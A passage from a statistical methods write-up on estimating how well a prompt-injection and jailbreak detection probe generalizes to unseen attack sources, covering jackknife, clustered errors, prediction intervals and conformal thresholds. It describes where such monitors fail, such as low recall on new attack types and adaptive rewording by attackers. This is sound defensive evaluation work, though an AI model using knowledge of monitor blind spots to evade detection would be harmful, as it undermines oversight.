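where Ā is the mean of the K averages. For 17 datasets, this needs only the 136 models that each leave out a pair. Each A₋ⱼ reflects the loss of Dⱼ both as a test set and as training data, so the estimate includes the training effects that stored scores miss. Efron and Stein (1981) proved an inequality that makes the method attractive for small benchmarks. If the datasets are independent, the sum of squares without the factor (K − 1)/K is, on average, at least as large as the variance of a LODO average over K − 1 datasets. The jackknife therefore tends to err on the side of caution, although any single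 estimate from 17 datasets can still be too low.

### An interval for the 17 accuracies

Fomin treats about 105,000 prompts as independent to get an interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC. Under the same assumption, the pooled accuracy of 81.8% would have a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. If the datasets are the independent units instead, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the macro-average.

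With the t multiplier of 2.12 (for K − 1 = 16 degrees of freedom) in place of 1.96, the interval is

80.6 ± 2.12 × 3.98, or about 72% to 89%.

This is the simplest defensible interval for the average over a population of datasets, and it requires only the published table of accuracies. However, it assumes that the 17 datasets are independent draws and leaves out the covariance between folds.

The interval also mixes recall and specificity. Separate intervals show how little is known about each:

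| Datasets | Number | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious (recall) | 6 | 73.2% | 21.2 points | 51% to 95% |
| All benign (specificity) | 5 | 93.5% | 6.7 points | 85% to 102% |
| Mixed (accuracy) | 6 | 77.2% | 11.4 points | 65% to 89% |
| All | 17 | 80.6% | 16.4 points | 72% to 89% |

Average recall on new sources of attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The upper limit for specificity is impossible because it exceeds 100%, which can happen because a t interval has no upper bound built in. One remedy is to compute the interval on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the limits back. This gives 80.5% to 99.4% for specificity, although the midpoint on the log-odds scale converts back to 96.4% rather than to the ordinary mean.

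Part of the spread among the 17 scores comes from the mix of dataset types. An evaluator can hold the mix fixed by always drawing six malicious, five benign and six mixed datasets. The standard error, with the usual correction for small groups, then falls from 4.0 to 3.6 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a much larger effect of this kind on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from draw to draw, and 99% when it was fixed. Fixing the mix makes sense if the target is an average over this particular mix of dataset types, but not if the mix in the population is itself unknown.

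### Clustered standard errors

Language-model evaluators more often handle related examples with a formula than with a bootstrap. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let s_ic be the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ the average over all *n* questions. The formula adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

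If answers to questions in the same cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, whereas the products roughly cancel if the answers are unrelated. Besides the threefold increase on DROP, Miller reports that the standard error grows by 88% on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and by 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

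Applied to Fomin's pooled accuracy, with datasets as clusters, the formula reduces to

SE_clustered ≈ √[Σᵢ (nᵢ/*n*)²(Yᵢ − Ȳ_w)²],

where Ȳ_w is the pooled accuracy of 81.8%. The result is 4.2 points, about 35 times the standard error for independent prompts. The increase is so much larger than on DROP because the clusters are huge. Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of *m* examples with correlation ρ between examples in the same cluster, it is

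deff = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In Fomin's results, ρ for whether the probe classifies a prompt correctly is only about 0.17. But the average dataset has about 6,200 prompts, so the design effect is around 1,050 and the standard error grows by a factor of about 32. (The clustered formula gives a somewhat larger factor because the datasets differ in size.)

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. This is right for a macro-average, where resampling datasets only approximates *s*/√K and takes longer to compute. Some metrics do need a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Pooled AUC is one, because it compares pairs of prompts and is not an average of dataset scores. The *evalci* (2026) software library for language-model evaluations offers this kind of bootstrap.

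Bootstrapping the pooled AUC by dataset takes little computation. The evaluator first computes Aᵢⱼ, the share of pairs in which a malicious prompt from Dᵢ outranks a benign prompt from Dⱼ, for every pair of datasets that has one. Fomin's benchmark has 12 datasets with malicious prompts and 11 with benign ones, so there are 132 such numbers. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the numbers of malicious and benign prompts, the AUC in a resample is

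AUC* = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢaᵢmⱼbⱼAᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ mᵢaᵢ × Σⱼ mⱼbⱼ).

If clustering widened the AUC interval by a factor of 35, as it did the standard error for pooled accuracy, the interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.98. The actual factor could be quite different.

### Why few blocks make the interval too narrow

The block bootstrap gave a slightly narrower interval than the t distribution, and the difference grows quickly with fewer datasets. This is partly because the bootstrap measures spread around the sample mean, which is always closer to the scores than the true mean is. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √((K − 1)/K), or 0.97 for 17 datasets and 0.89 for five. Percentile intervals also extend roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, while the t distribution requires 2.12 for 17 datasets and 2.78 for five. Together, these make the bootstrap interval about 10%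 too narrow with 17 datasets and 37% too narrow with five. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, and five datasets can produce only 126 different ones.

The bootstrap also cannot draw a kind of dataset that the benchmark lacks. When most accuracies are near the ceiling and a few are very low, the distribution has a long lower tail, which a small benchmark may miss. The average is then too high and the standard deviation too small, so the interval tends to miss by being too high. A t interval has the same weakness, and neither method could have accounted for the later scores on xLAM and APIGen-MT.

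Econometricians have studied few-cluster problems for decades, because policy studies often compare only a few dozen states or regions. Their standard corrections for clustered standard errors are called CV1, CV2 and CV3. CV1 multiplies the variance by about K/(K − 1). CV2 and CV3 enlarge each cluster's deviations to account for its influence on the fitted average, and CV3 is equivalent to a jackknife that drops one cluster at a time. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) develops new corrections for the same problem.

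For a macro-average of stored scores, all three corrections give exactly the textbook standard error, *s*/√K, because every dataset has the same weight. The corrections matter for pooled accuracy because BIPIA contributes 14% of the prompts and HarmBench 0.4%. CV3 raises the clustered standard error of pooled accuracy from 4.2 to 4.6 points.

Simulations show how far coverage falls when clusters are few. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) simulated regressions with clustered errors (this Miller is an economist, not the author of the work on language-model evaluations). Qiu measured coverage on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its templates into many arithmetic problems. The table compares their results with exact calculations for the mean of independent, normally distributed scores:

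| Nominal 95% interval | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap standard error × 1.96, normal scores | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| t interval, normal scores | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96, Cameron and colleagues | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| CV3 standard error, Cameron and colleagues | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Bootstrap over templates, Qiu | not tested | 85% | 93% |

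Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) obtained somewhat better results with simulated state laws. Coverage was about 94% with 20 states, 92% with 10 and 88% with six. Unequal cluster sizes lower coverage further. In the simulations by Cameron and colleagues, coverage with 10 clusters fell from about 88% to 82% when half the clusters were five times as large as the others.

Qiu's results are especially relevant because they come from language models rather than an invented distribution. The bootstrap over 10 templates did worse than the normal calculation predicts, probably because the evaluation drew templates separately at three difficulty levels, leaving only three or four per level. Qiu repeated the test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Coverage was 91% with tasks from eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository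 it was zero, because every resample was identical and the interval had no width. An evaluator who tests a safety classifier on two or three held-out datasets should not bootstrap over them.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed a bootstrap that performed remarkably well in their simulations even with five clusters. It keeps every cluster in every resample and randomizes the signs of the deviations instead. For a LODO average, it tests a candidate value μ₀ as follows:

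1. Subtract μ₀ from each held-out score.
2. Multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random and add μ₀ back.
3. Compute the t statistic of the new scores, (mean − μ₀) divided by the standard error.
4. Repeat, and let the p-value be the share of t statistics at least as large, ignoring sign, as the one from the original scores.

The 95% interval contains every μ₀ with a p-value of at least 5%. With 17 datasets there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 sign patterns, few enough for a computer to try them all. The interval for Fomin's macro-average again runs from about 72% to 89%. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, notes that the wild bootstrap often agrees with t intervals when clusters are not too few or too different from one another.

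The method has too few sign patterns when there are few datasets. Five datasets have 32 patterns, which give at most 16 different absolute t statistics. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 6%, so no candidate value can be rejected at the 5% level and there is no finite 95% interval. The standard version therefore can't be used for Fomin's five all-benign datasets. Webb (2013) proposed random multipliers with six possible values instead of two, which largely removes this problem, although the extra patterns don't add information about the population.

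*Randomization Inference* (2024) also points out that, when the number of clusters is small and fixed, known guarantees for the wild bootstrap require covariates to be similar across clusters, which is rather restrictive. A macro-average has no covariates, so that condition is easy to meet. But flipping signs also treats the scores as symmetric around their mean, and Fomin's scores are not. The HarmBench score is 38 points below the average, and no score can be more than 20 points above it.

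The wild bootstrap is more useful for regressions, where no simple t interval is available. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used it to check a regression on results from 22 tasks, with each task's paraphrases and repeated runs forming one cluster. The p-value rose roughly tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion. A safety evaluator might similarly regress held-out scores on dataset properties such as language or length. If only one or two datasets have the property, the wild bootstrap can fail badly. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that with a single treated cluster, it may almost never reject even a false hypothesis.

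### The t-test on group estimates

Ibragimov and Müller (2010) proposed a simpler method, which computes a separate estimate from each group and applies an ordinary t-test to those estimates. The test remains valid at the 5% level, though somewhat conservative, even when some estimates are much noisier than others. Safety benchmarks often differ in this way. For example, accuracy measured on 400 prompts from HarmBench is far noisier than accuracy measured on 15,000 from BIPIA. The t interval for Fomin's macro-average uses this method, with each dataset as a group.

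The guarantee requires the group estimates to be independent and approximately normal with a common mean. Large groups make each estimate nearly normal in many economic applications. In LODO, large datasets make each accuracy a precise measure of performance on its own source, but they don't make the differences between sources normal. The t interval therefore depends on an assumption about the population of datasets that 17 scores can barely test.

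An evaluator can also average related datasets before the t-test. Averaging within the three attack categories leaves 13 groups and gives an interval of about 76% to 90%. Grouping narrows the interval here because scores differed more within categories than between them. It also changes what is being estimated, since each category now counts once. An evaluator should therefore choose the groups before seeing the scores.

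### Finding influential datasets

Dropping one dataset at a time also shows which datasets affect the result most. With stored scores, Fomin's macro-average ranges from 79.4% without Dolly to about 83% without HarmBench. HarmBench has a larger effect on the apparent uncertainty, because it accounts for a third of the sum of squared deviations. Without it, the standard deviation falls from 16.4 to 13.6 points, and the t interval becomes about 76% to 90%.

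This is a reason to report HarmBench's influence, but not to remove HarmBench. A low score on a legitimate set of attacks is evidence about the lower tail of scores, which a small benchmark is likely to underrepresent. Removal would be justified if inspection revealed a fault unrelated to the classifier, such as wrong labels.

A histogram of the bootstrap averages can also show how much one dataset affects the result. HarmBench is missing from about 36% of resamples, and the averages of those resamples centre on about 83%. A more extreme dataset could split the histogram into separate peaks, according to how many times each resample included it. A standard error would then be a poor summary, and the evaluator should show the average with and without that dataset.

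Repeating the check with retrained models, as in the jackknife, can give a different ranking, because a dataset with an average score may still matter a great deal as training data. Stored scores do not measure that effect.

### Bringing in outside information

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, and most of the reading and mathematics tests in Miller's examples have hundreds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many newer benchmarks are too small for methods based on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, both ordinary and clustered CLT intervals contained the true value too rarely.

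They recommend a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior distribution for the unknown quantities. Overall performance θ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each cluster has its own success rate, θ_t, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(*d* + 1). A small *d* means that clusters differ greatly. The model gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing θ if the prior and the model are right. Of the methods they tested, only this one had correct coverage at all sample sizes.

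The comparison favours the Bayesian intervals because the simulated values came from the same priors that the analysis assumed, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and found that coverage generally stayed at least as good as with CLT methods. However, the prior for *d* still matters with few datasets. Fomin's six recalls correspond to a *d* of about 3.4, and the prior gives only a 3% chance of a value that high. The prior would therefore pull the estimate towards greater differences between datasets and probably widen the interval. An evaluator who uses this model should report the result under more than one prior.

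Qiu instead estimates the variation between sources from earlier evaluations. On GSM-Symbolic, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. Ordinary intervals did not reflect this difference, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Qiu estimated ρ from separate questions and multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even when all the tasks came from one repository. But with 10 templates, corrected coverage was only 76% for a metric that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

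A team that can test its probe on only five datasets could likewise take its standard deviation from a larger study. If the team used its own standard deviation of, say, 16.4 points, the t interval would extend 20 points on either side of the average. If it took the same standard deviation from Fomin's 17 datasets, the multiplier would fall from 2.78 to 2.12 and the interval would extend about 16 points. This is valid only if the new probe's performance varies across datasets about as much as Fomin's did. Qiu cautions that ρ is specific to a combination of model and benchmark. Among 129 systems tested on SWE-bench, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 even after excluding the most extreme 10%.

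Qiu's results also show that an interval can be narrower when the target is a finite collection and the evaluator draws a large share of it at random, because less remains unknown. The variance between sources is then multiplied by 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the number drawn and *T* the number in the collection. Omitting this factor caused errors of 13% to 35% in Qiu's predictions. For 17 datasets drawn at random from a catalogue of 40, it would reduce a standard error of 4.0 points to about 3.0. The reduction does not apply to hand-picked datasets or to claims about data outside the catalogue.

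## Predicting performance on the next unseen dataset

A company that is about to let its AI agent read calendar invitations wants to know what share of the attacks from this new source its probe will catch. It needs a prediction interval, which is designed to contain the recall on one new source. A confidence interval for average recall describes the average over many sources, so recall on a single source can fall outside it. For Fomin's six all-malicious datasets, the 95% confidence interval for average recall runs from 51% to 95%, and recall on HarmBench was below it, at 42.8%.

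Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, compare two collections of medical studies. One has eight real trials whose results differ no more than chance would explain. The other has 80 invented studies whose effects vary widely. Both have the same average effect, and their confidence intervals also match because the larger number of studies in the second collection offsets the larger variation. A doctor could expect much the same effect in a new hospital only in the first case.

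### Why more datasets do not close the interval

Suppose the test sets are so large that each score equals μ + uᵢ, the population mean plus a dataset effect with variance τ². The gap between the next score and the average of the K scores so far then has two sources. The next dataset has its own effect, with variance τ², and the average misses μ by an error with variance τ²/K. If the datasets are independent, the variances add:

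Var(Y_new − Ȳ) = τ² + τ²/K.

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. If the dataset effects are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval is

Ȳ ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/K),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *t* comes from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The six recalls (90.8, 42.8, 98.9, 71.4, 79.4 and 55.8) have a mean of 73.2% and a standard deviation of 21.2 points. The interval is 73.2 ± 2.57 × 21.2 × 1.08, or 14% to 132%. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, the prediction is that the probe will catch somewhere between 14% and all of the attacks from a new source.

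If the standard deviation stayed at 21.2 points, further datasets would have the following effect:

| Number of datasets | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for one new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ± 22 points | ± 59 points |
| 17 | ± 11 points | ± 46 points |
| 100 | ± 4 points | ± 42 points |
| Unlimited | ± 0 points | ± 41 points |

With K datasets, the prediction interval is √(K + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval, so using one in place of the other becomes more misleading as K grows.

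In one respect, prediction is easier than estimating the average. Scores from different folds have an unknown covariance *c*, which the usual standard error misses. If the next score has the same covariance *c* with the earlier ones, then

Var(Y_new − Ȳ) = (*s*² − *c*)(1 + 1/K),

where *s*² is now the true variance of a score. The sample variance estimates exactly *s*² − *c*, so the unknown covariance cancels. A badly labelled training dataset that lowers all the held-out scores will probably lower the final model's score on the next dataset too, and the interval will already be centred on the lower level. The cancellation is only approximate for LODO, because each old dataset also helped to train the other folds' models and the new one did not.

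### Random-effects meta-analysis

The calculation above gives every dataset equal weight and does not separate test-set noise from real differences. Random-effects meta-analysis does both. Medical researchers use it to combine studies whose true effects differ, and it treats those effects as draws from a common distribution. For the six recalls, it works as follows:

1. Compute the within-dataset variance, vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. It ranges from 0.1 squared points for InjecAgent to 6.1 for HarmBench and averages 1.8.
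2. Estimate the between-dataset variance by subtracting that average from the sample variance of the scores. This gives τ² = 448 − 1.8, or about 446, and τ is 21.1 points.
3. Weight each score by wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²). Because τ² is so large, the weights differ by less than 2%, and the weighted mean, 73.3%, is almost the same as the ordinary one.
4. Compute the standard error of the mean, SE = 1/√(Σwᵢ), which is 8.6 points.
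5. Compute the prediction interval, mean ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²).

Higgins and colleagues proposed the last formula with K − 2 degrees of freedom. For six datasets, *t* is then 2.78 instead of 2.57, and the lower limit falls from 14% to about 10%. They describe K − 2 as a compromise that allows for having only noisy estimates of the true effects in a meta-analysis and still works with as few as three studies. Fomin's test sets are large enough to estimate each dataset's recall almost exactly, so K − 1 is the better choice here.

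*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the prediction interval formula depends on normality in a way the confidence interval does not. The average of many scores tends towards a normal distribution even when individual scores are not normally distributed. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For recall, that would be 94 points on either side, wide enough to include every possible value.

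Setting τ² = 0, which assumes that recall is the same on every source, shows how much the between-dataset variance matters. The weights are then 1/vᵢ, so InjecAgent alone gets 44% of the weight. Average recall becomes 85.8%, with a 95% interval of ±0.4 points, and none of the six recalls falls inside that interval.

The method that software uses to estimate τ² can reintroduce some of this problem. The DerSimonian–Laird estimator, a common choice, also relies on the weights 1/vᵢ. For the six recalls, it gives 94% of the weight to InjecAgent, Mosscap and LLMail, whose scores are relatively close together, so the estimate of τ² falls from 446 to 244 and the lower prediction limit rises from 10% to 26%. Restricted maximum likelihood, the other common choice, gives nearly the same answer as the simple subtraction. Either of those two is a better choice than DerSimonian–Laird when test sets differ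 greatly in size.

A company with a minimum requirement may find a probability more useful than an interval. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* proposes reporting the expected share of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. The equivalent here is the chance that the probe catches fewer than half the attacks from a new source. Under the t distribution, that chance is about 18%, close to the observed rate of one dataset in six.

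### Recall on a logit scale

An upper limit of 132% is impossible for recall. Computing the interval on the log-odds (logit) scale, as for specificity, keeps the limit below 100%.

The logits of the six recalls average 1.50, which corresponds to a recall of 82%, with a standard deviation of 1.72. With K − 1 degrees of freedom, the results on the two scales are:

| Scale | Centre | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Chance of recall below 50% |
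|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 73% | 51% to 95% | 14% to 100% (ceiling) | 18% |
| Logit | 82% | 42% to 96% | 4% to 99.8% | 23% |

The upper limits are now below 100%, but the lower limit has dropped by ten points because of InjecAgent, the dataset with the best score. Its recall of 98.9% is an extreme value on the logit scale and accounts for 61% of the sum of squared deviations. If the probe had caught only 95% of InjecAgent's attacks, the lower prediction limit would have risen from 4% to 10%, even though the probe would have performed worse. The logit scale also has no finite value for a recall of 100%, which two of Fomin's other classifiers achieved on InjecAgent. Analysts usually add half a prompt to the counts of hits and misses to avoid this problem, but with so few datasets the result can depend heavily on that choice.

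The medical review *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea* used the logit scale because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. It approximated the prediction interval as the mean plus or minus 2τ, which ignores the uncertainty in the mean and in τ. This is reasonable with many studies, but for the six recalls it would raise the lower limit from 4% to 13%. The review also did not report a pooled figure when the prediction interval was wider than 10%. That rule would exclude reporting an average recall for Fomin's results.

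Neither scale is clearly right for six scores, so an evaluator can report both. On either scale, it would not be surprising if the probe missed most attacks from a new source.

### The precedent in clinical prediction

Medical statisticians have combined LODO with prediction intervals for years, under the name internal-external cross-validation. *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies* (Royston, Parmar and Sylvester, 2004) developed the approach for models of bladder cancer survival. It measured how well the model separated patients with good prospects from those with poor ones in each left-out study. *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models* (Debray, Moons and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to a safety classifier's task.

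van Es, Takada and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*, provide a complete example. They built a model that estimates the probability of a blood clot in the lungs, using data on 28,305 patients from 16 studies. They left out each study in turn and combined the 16 results by random-effects meta-analysis. They report two measures. One is the c-statistic, which for this kind of outcome is the same as AUC. The other is the ratio of observed to predicted cases, which is 1 when the model predicts the right number.

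| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Range over 16 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Observed/predicted cases | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.14 | 0.55 to 1.79 | 0.58 to 1.69 |

All 16 AUCs lie inside the prediction interval, but only half lie inside the confidence interval. The prediction interval is about four times as wide, as the factor √(K + 1) implies for K = 16 studies. The second row shows that the model predicts almost exactly the right number of cases on average, but in a new hospital it could plausibly predict nearly twice as many as occur, or only a little over half as many. Its ranking of patients generalizes to new hospitals much better than its probabilities do. Fomin's probe has a similar weakness, since its best threshold varied widely between datasets.

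Debray and colleagues suggest ways to adjust a model to a new population. The simplest is to use an average intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of predicted risk. Another, which Steyerberg and colleagues used, is to take the intercept from the study with the most similar share of cases. A third is to calculate the intercept from the known share of cases in the new population. An operator who knew roughly what share of incoming emails were attacks could similarly shift a probe's scores to match that share. This might remove part of the between-dataset variance, but attack rates are harder to know than disease rates and can change overnight.

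Clinical researchers have applied the method to very different numbers of groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes a heart-failure study of 871,687 people from 225 general practices, which is enough practices to estimate the variation between them well. *Developing clinical prediction models* mentions HIV models tested by leaving out one of three countries. With three groups, the multiplier in the formula of Higgins and colleagues is 12.7, so a prediction interval would be almost useless. The number of datasets in most safety benchmarks is closer to three than to 225.

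*Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* says that poor performance in an omitted study may warrant excluding that study, but this advice transfers badly to safety classifiers. A doctor can restrict a clinical model to the kinds of patients on whom it works, whereas a company cannot restrict attackers to the kinds of attack its probe detects. Removing HarmBench would therefore narrow the interval without improving the probe's performance on the next source. The title of Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, applies to both fields.

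### Coverage with few datasets

A 95% prediction interval is guaranteed to contain 95% of new scores only on average, across many evaluators who each collect K datasets and compute an interval. A single evaluator's interval could contain far fewer.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses to measure how much coverage varies from one interval to the next. With five studies and large true differences between them, one method's intervals covered close to 95% of the true effects on average. But about 60% of those intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. With seven studies, intervals from the formula of Higgins and colleagues covered 80% to 90% on average, although half of them covered at least 98%. Coverage became concentrated near 95% only with about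 100 studies.

Average coverage should be better for Fomin's recalls, because the test-set noise is negligible and the t interval with K − 1 degrees of freedom is exact for normal scores. Coverage is still uneven, because six datasets that happen to have similar scores produce a short interval in the wrong place, and we can't detect this from the six scores alone.

Mátrai and colleagues also found that moderately skewed or two-peaked distributions changed average coverage very little. However, their most skewed distribution was far less skewed than the scores in the later extension of Fomin's benchmark, where most datasets scored above 90% and a few scored near zero.

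### Bounds that need no distribution

An evaluator can avoid assuming a shape for the score distribution by using only the order of the scores. If K + 1 datasets are exchangeable, the newest has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of having the lowest score.

LODO complicates this because each score comes from a different model, but the datasets can still be compared in pairs. The fold model f₋ᵢ trained on neither Dᵢ nor the new dataset, so its scores on the two are comparable. In principle, the same comparison could be made for every pair among the K + 1 datasets, each time with a model trained on the other K − 1. At most one dataset can score lower than its partner in every comparison, since two such datasets would each have to score lower than the other. Under exchangeability, every dataset is equally likely to be that one, so the new dataset has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of scoring below every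 Dᵢ under the corresponding fold models. The bound is approximate for the final model because it trains on one more dataset.

With six datasets, the chance that the next one scores below the lowest so far is at most 1/7, or 14%. The lowest recall, 42.8%, is therefore a lower bound for the next dataset with 86% confidence. The t distribution gives a similar bound of 46% at the same confidence level. At 95% confidence, the t distribution extrapolates below the lowest score, while the ranking method gives only a lower bound of zero. For the ranking method to give a useful one-sided 95% bound, the number of datasets K must satisfy 1/(K + 1) ≤ 0.05, so at least 19 are required. A two-sided 95% interval requires at least 39.

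Often an evaluator wants to know whether a finished classifier meets a fixed standard, such as 80% recall. Let *q* be the share of sources in the population on which it would fail. The chance that it passes on K independent sources is (1 − *q*)^K. The largest *q* for which this chance is still at least 5% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

If a classifier passes on all 17 datasets, the upper bound on its failure rate on new datasets is 16%, or about one in six. The bound rises to 25% if the classifier fails on one of the 17. If only six datasets are available and it passes on all of them, the bound is 39%.

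The same formula gives the number of datasets that a claim needs:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Datasets needed with no failures | Datasets needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on at most half of sources | 5 | 8 |
| Fails on at most 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Fails on at most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Fails on at most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Fails on at most 1% | 299 | 473 |

A 95% bound on the next score needs only 19 datasets, but 59 are needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% given the benchmark at hand. The bound from 19 datasets is right 95% of the time on average over all the benchmarks an evaluator might have collected, including unlucky ones. Mátrai and colleagues found the same gap between average and individual coverage.

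The pass-or-fail formula applies to one fixed classifier and datasets it did not train on. LODO tests K different models whose training data overlap, so passing in every fold is only rough evidence for the bound. To support the bound properly, an evaluator needs to test the finished classifier on fresh datasets.

### Conformal prediction for a new source

Conformal prediction generalizes the argument about ranks into a method for setting thresholds. In its basic form, it uses the scores of past examples to find a cutoff that a new example's score will exceed with at most a chosen probability α. It assumes that the examples are exchangeable, but prompts pooled from different datasets are not.

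*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) adapts conformal prediction to grouped data. Its simplest method draws one example at random from each group. These examples are exchangeable with one drawn at random from a new group, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. The sample size is then the number of datasets, and 10,000 prompts from Enron still supply only one example. Drawing repeatedly and averaging the results uses more of the data, but the guaranteed bound on the error rate doubles from α to 2α, although in practice the error rate stays close to α.

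Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every example and give each group equal weight. For a company that wants to limit false alarms on a new benign source, their method works like this:

1. Train the classifier on some datasets and set aside K₁ others that contain benign prompts.
2. Score the benign prompts in the set-aside datasets. Give each prompt from a dataset with nₖ such prompts a weight of 1/((K₁ + 1)nₖ).
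3. Assign the remaining weight, 1/(K₁ + 1), to an infinitely high score, which stands for the unseen source.
4. Set the threshold at the point where the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α, and flag only prompts above it.

If the datasets are exchangeable, and so are the prompts within each one, a benign prompt from a new source is flagged with probability at most α. For a false positive rate of 5%, the weight on the infinite score must be no more than 5%, which again requires at least 19 datasets. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the classifier flags nothing. Eleven of Fomin's datasets contain benign prompts. Setting aside all 11 would guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1/12, or 8.3%, but would leave no benign prompts for training. Lee and colleagues also adapt the jackknife+, a leave-one-out method that avoids having to set datasets aside.

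The guarantee is again an average over sources. An average false positive rate of 5% could mean 5% on every source, or 0% on 19 sources and 100% on the twentieth. A company whose agent handles only the twentieth would have to switch the classifier off. Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that limits how much the errors can concentrate in this way, but it applies to repeated measurements of the same item, whereas a safety dataset contains many different prompts.

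### When the next dataset is different in kind

The later extension of Fomin's benchmark provides a rough test of these methods. The 17 original accuracies give a 95% prediction interval from about 45% to 100%. Eight of the 11 new scores fell inside it and three fell below, although at most one miss would be expected. Separating benign datasets from attacks doesn't help. The five original all-benign datasets give a specificity interval from 73% to 100%, or from 22% to nearly 100% when calculated on the logit scale. Specificity was far below both lower limits on xLAM and APIGen-MT, whose tool-use requests were unlike any benign data in the original benchmark.

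Higgins and colleagues treat exchangeability as a judgement that effects may differ but that nobody can say in advance which will be larger. They reject the idea that studies are a random sample, since researchers design each study in light of earlier ones. If a known property affects the results, only the variation left after accounting for it can be exchangeable. An evaluator who knows that the next source consists of tool calls, and that no earlier source did, knows of such a property and should not apply any of these intervals to that source.

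A t-based interval has the wrong position and width if the new source comes from another population. The rank bound and the conformal threshold tolerate some dependence between datasets, but they are valid only if the next source arises in the same way as the others. The conformal threshold can also fail within a source, for example when an attacker rewords each message after seeing the last one blocked.

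The pass-or-fail bound is the most fragile because it also requires independence. Suppose one randomly chosen language model wrote all 17 datasets, and a classifier passes on datasets written by 70% of such models but fails on datasets written by the rest. The classifier will pass on all 17 datasets 70% of the time. In those cases, the upper bound on its failure rate will be 16%, although the true rate across models is 30%. The rank bound still holds, but only for an 18th dataset written by the same model.

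Data from the new source reduce uncertainty more than further datasets from elsewhere. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the conformal approach to cases where the analyst already has some observations from the new group. Even measuring recall directly on a small sample from the new source is more precise than predicting it from other datasets. If recall on the new source is near 73%, ten labelled attacks chosen at random from it give a margin of error of roughly 28 points, and 100 give about 9. Predicting from an unlimited number of other datasets would leave a margin of 41 points.

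## Comparing two classifiers on the same held-out datasets

An evaluator who cannot predict a probe's score on a new source may still be able to tell which of two probes is better. A dataset that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the other, and comparing their scores dataset by dataset cancels this shared difficulty.

### Why pairing helps

Suppose classifiers A and B have held-out scores on the same K datasets. Their scores on dataset i are

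Y_Aᵢ = μ_A + uᵢ + v_Aᵢ and Y_Bᵢ = μ_B + uᵢ + v_Bᵢ,

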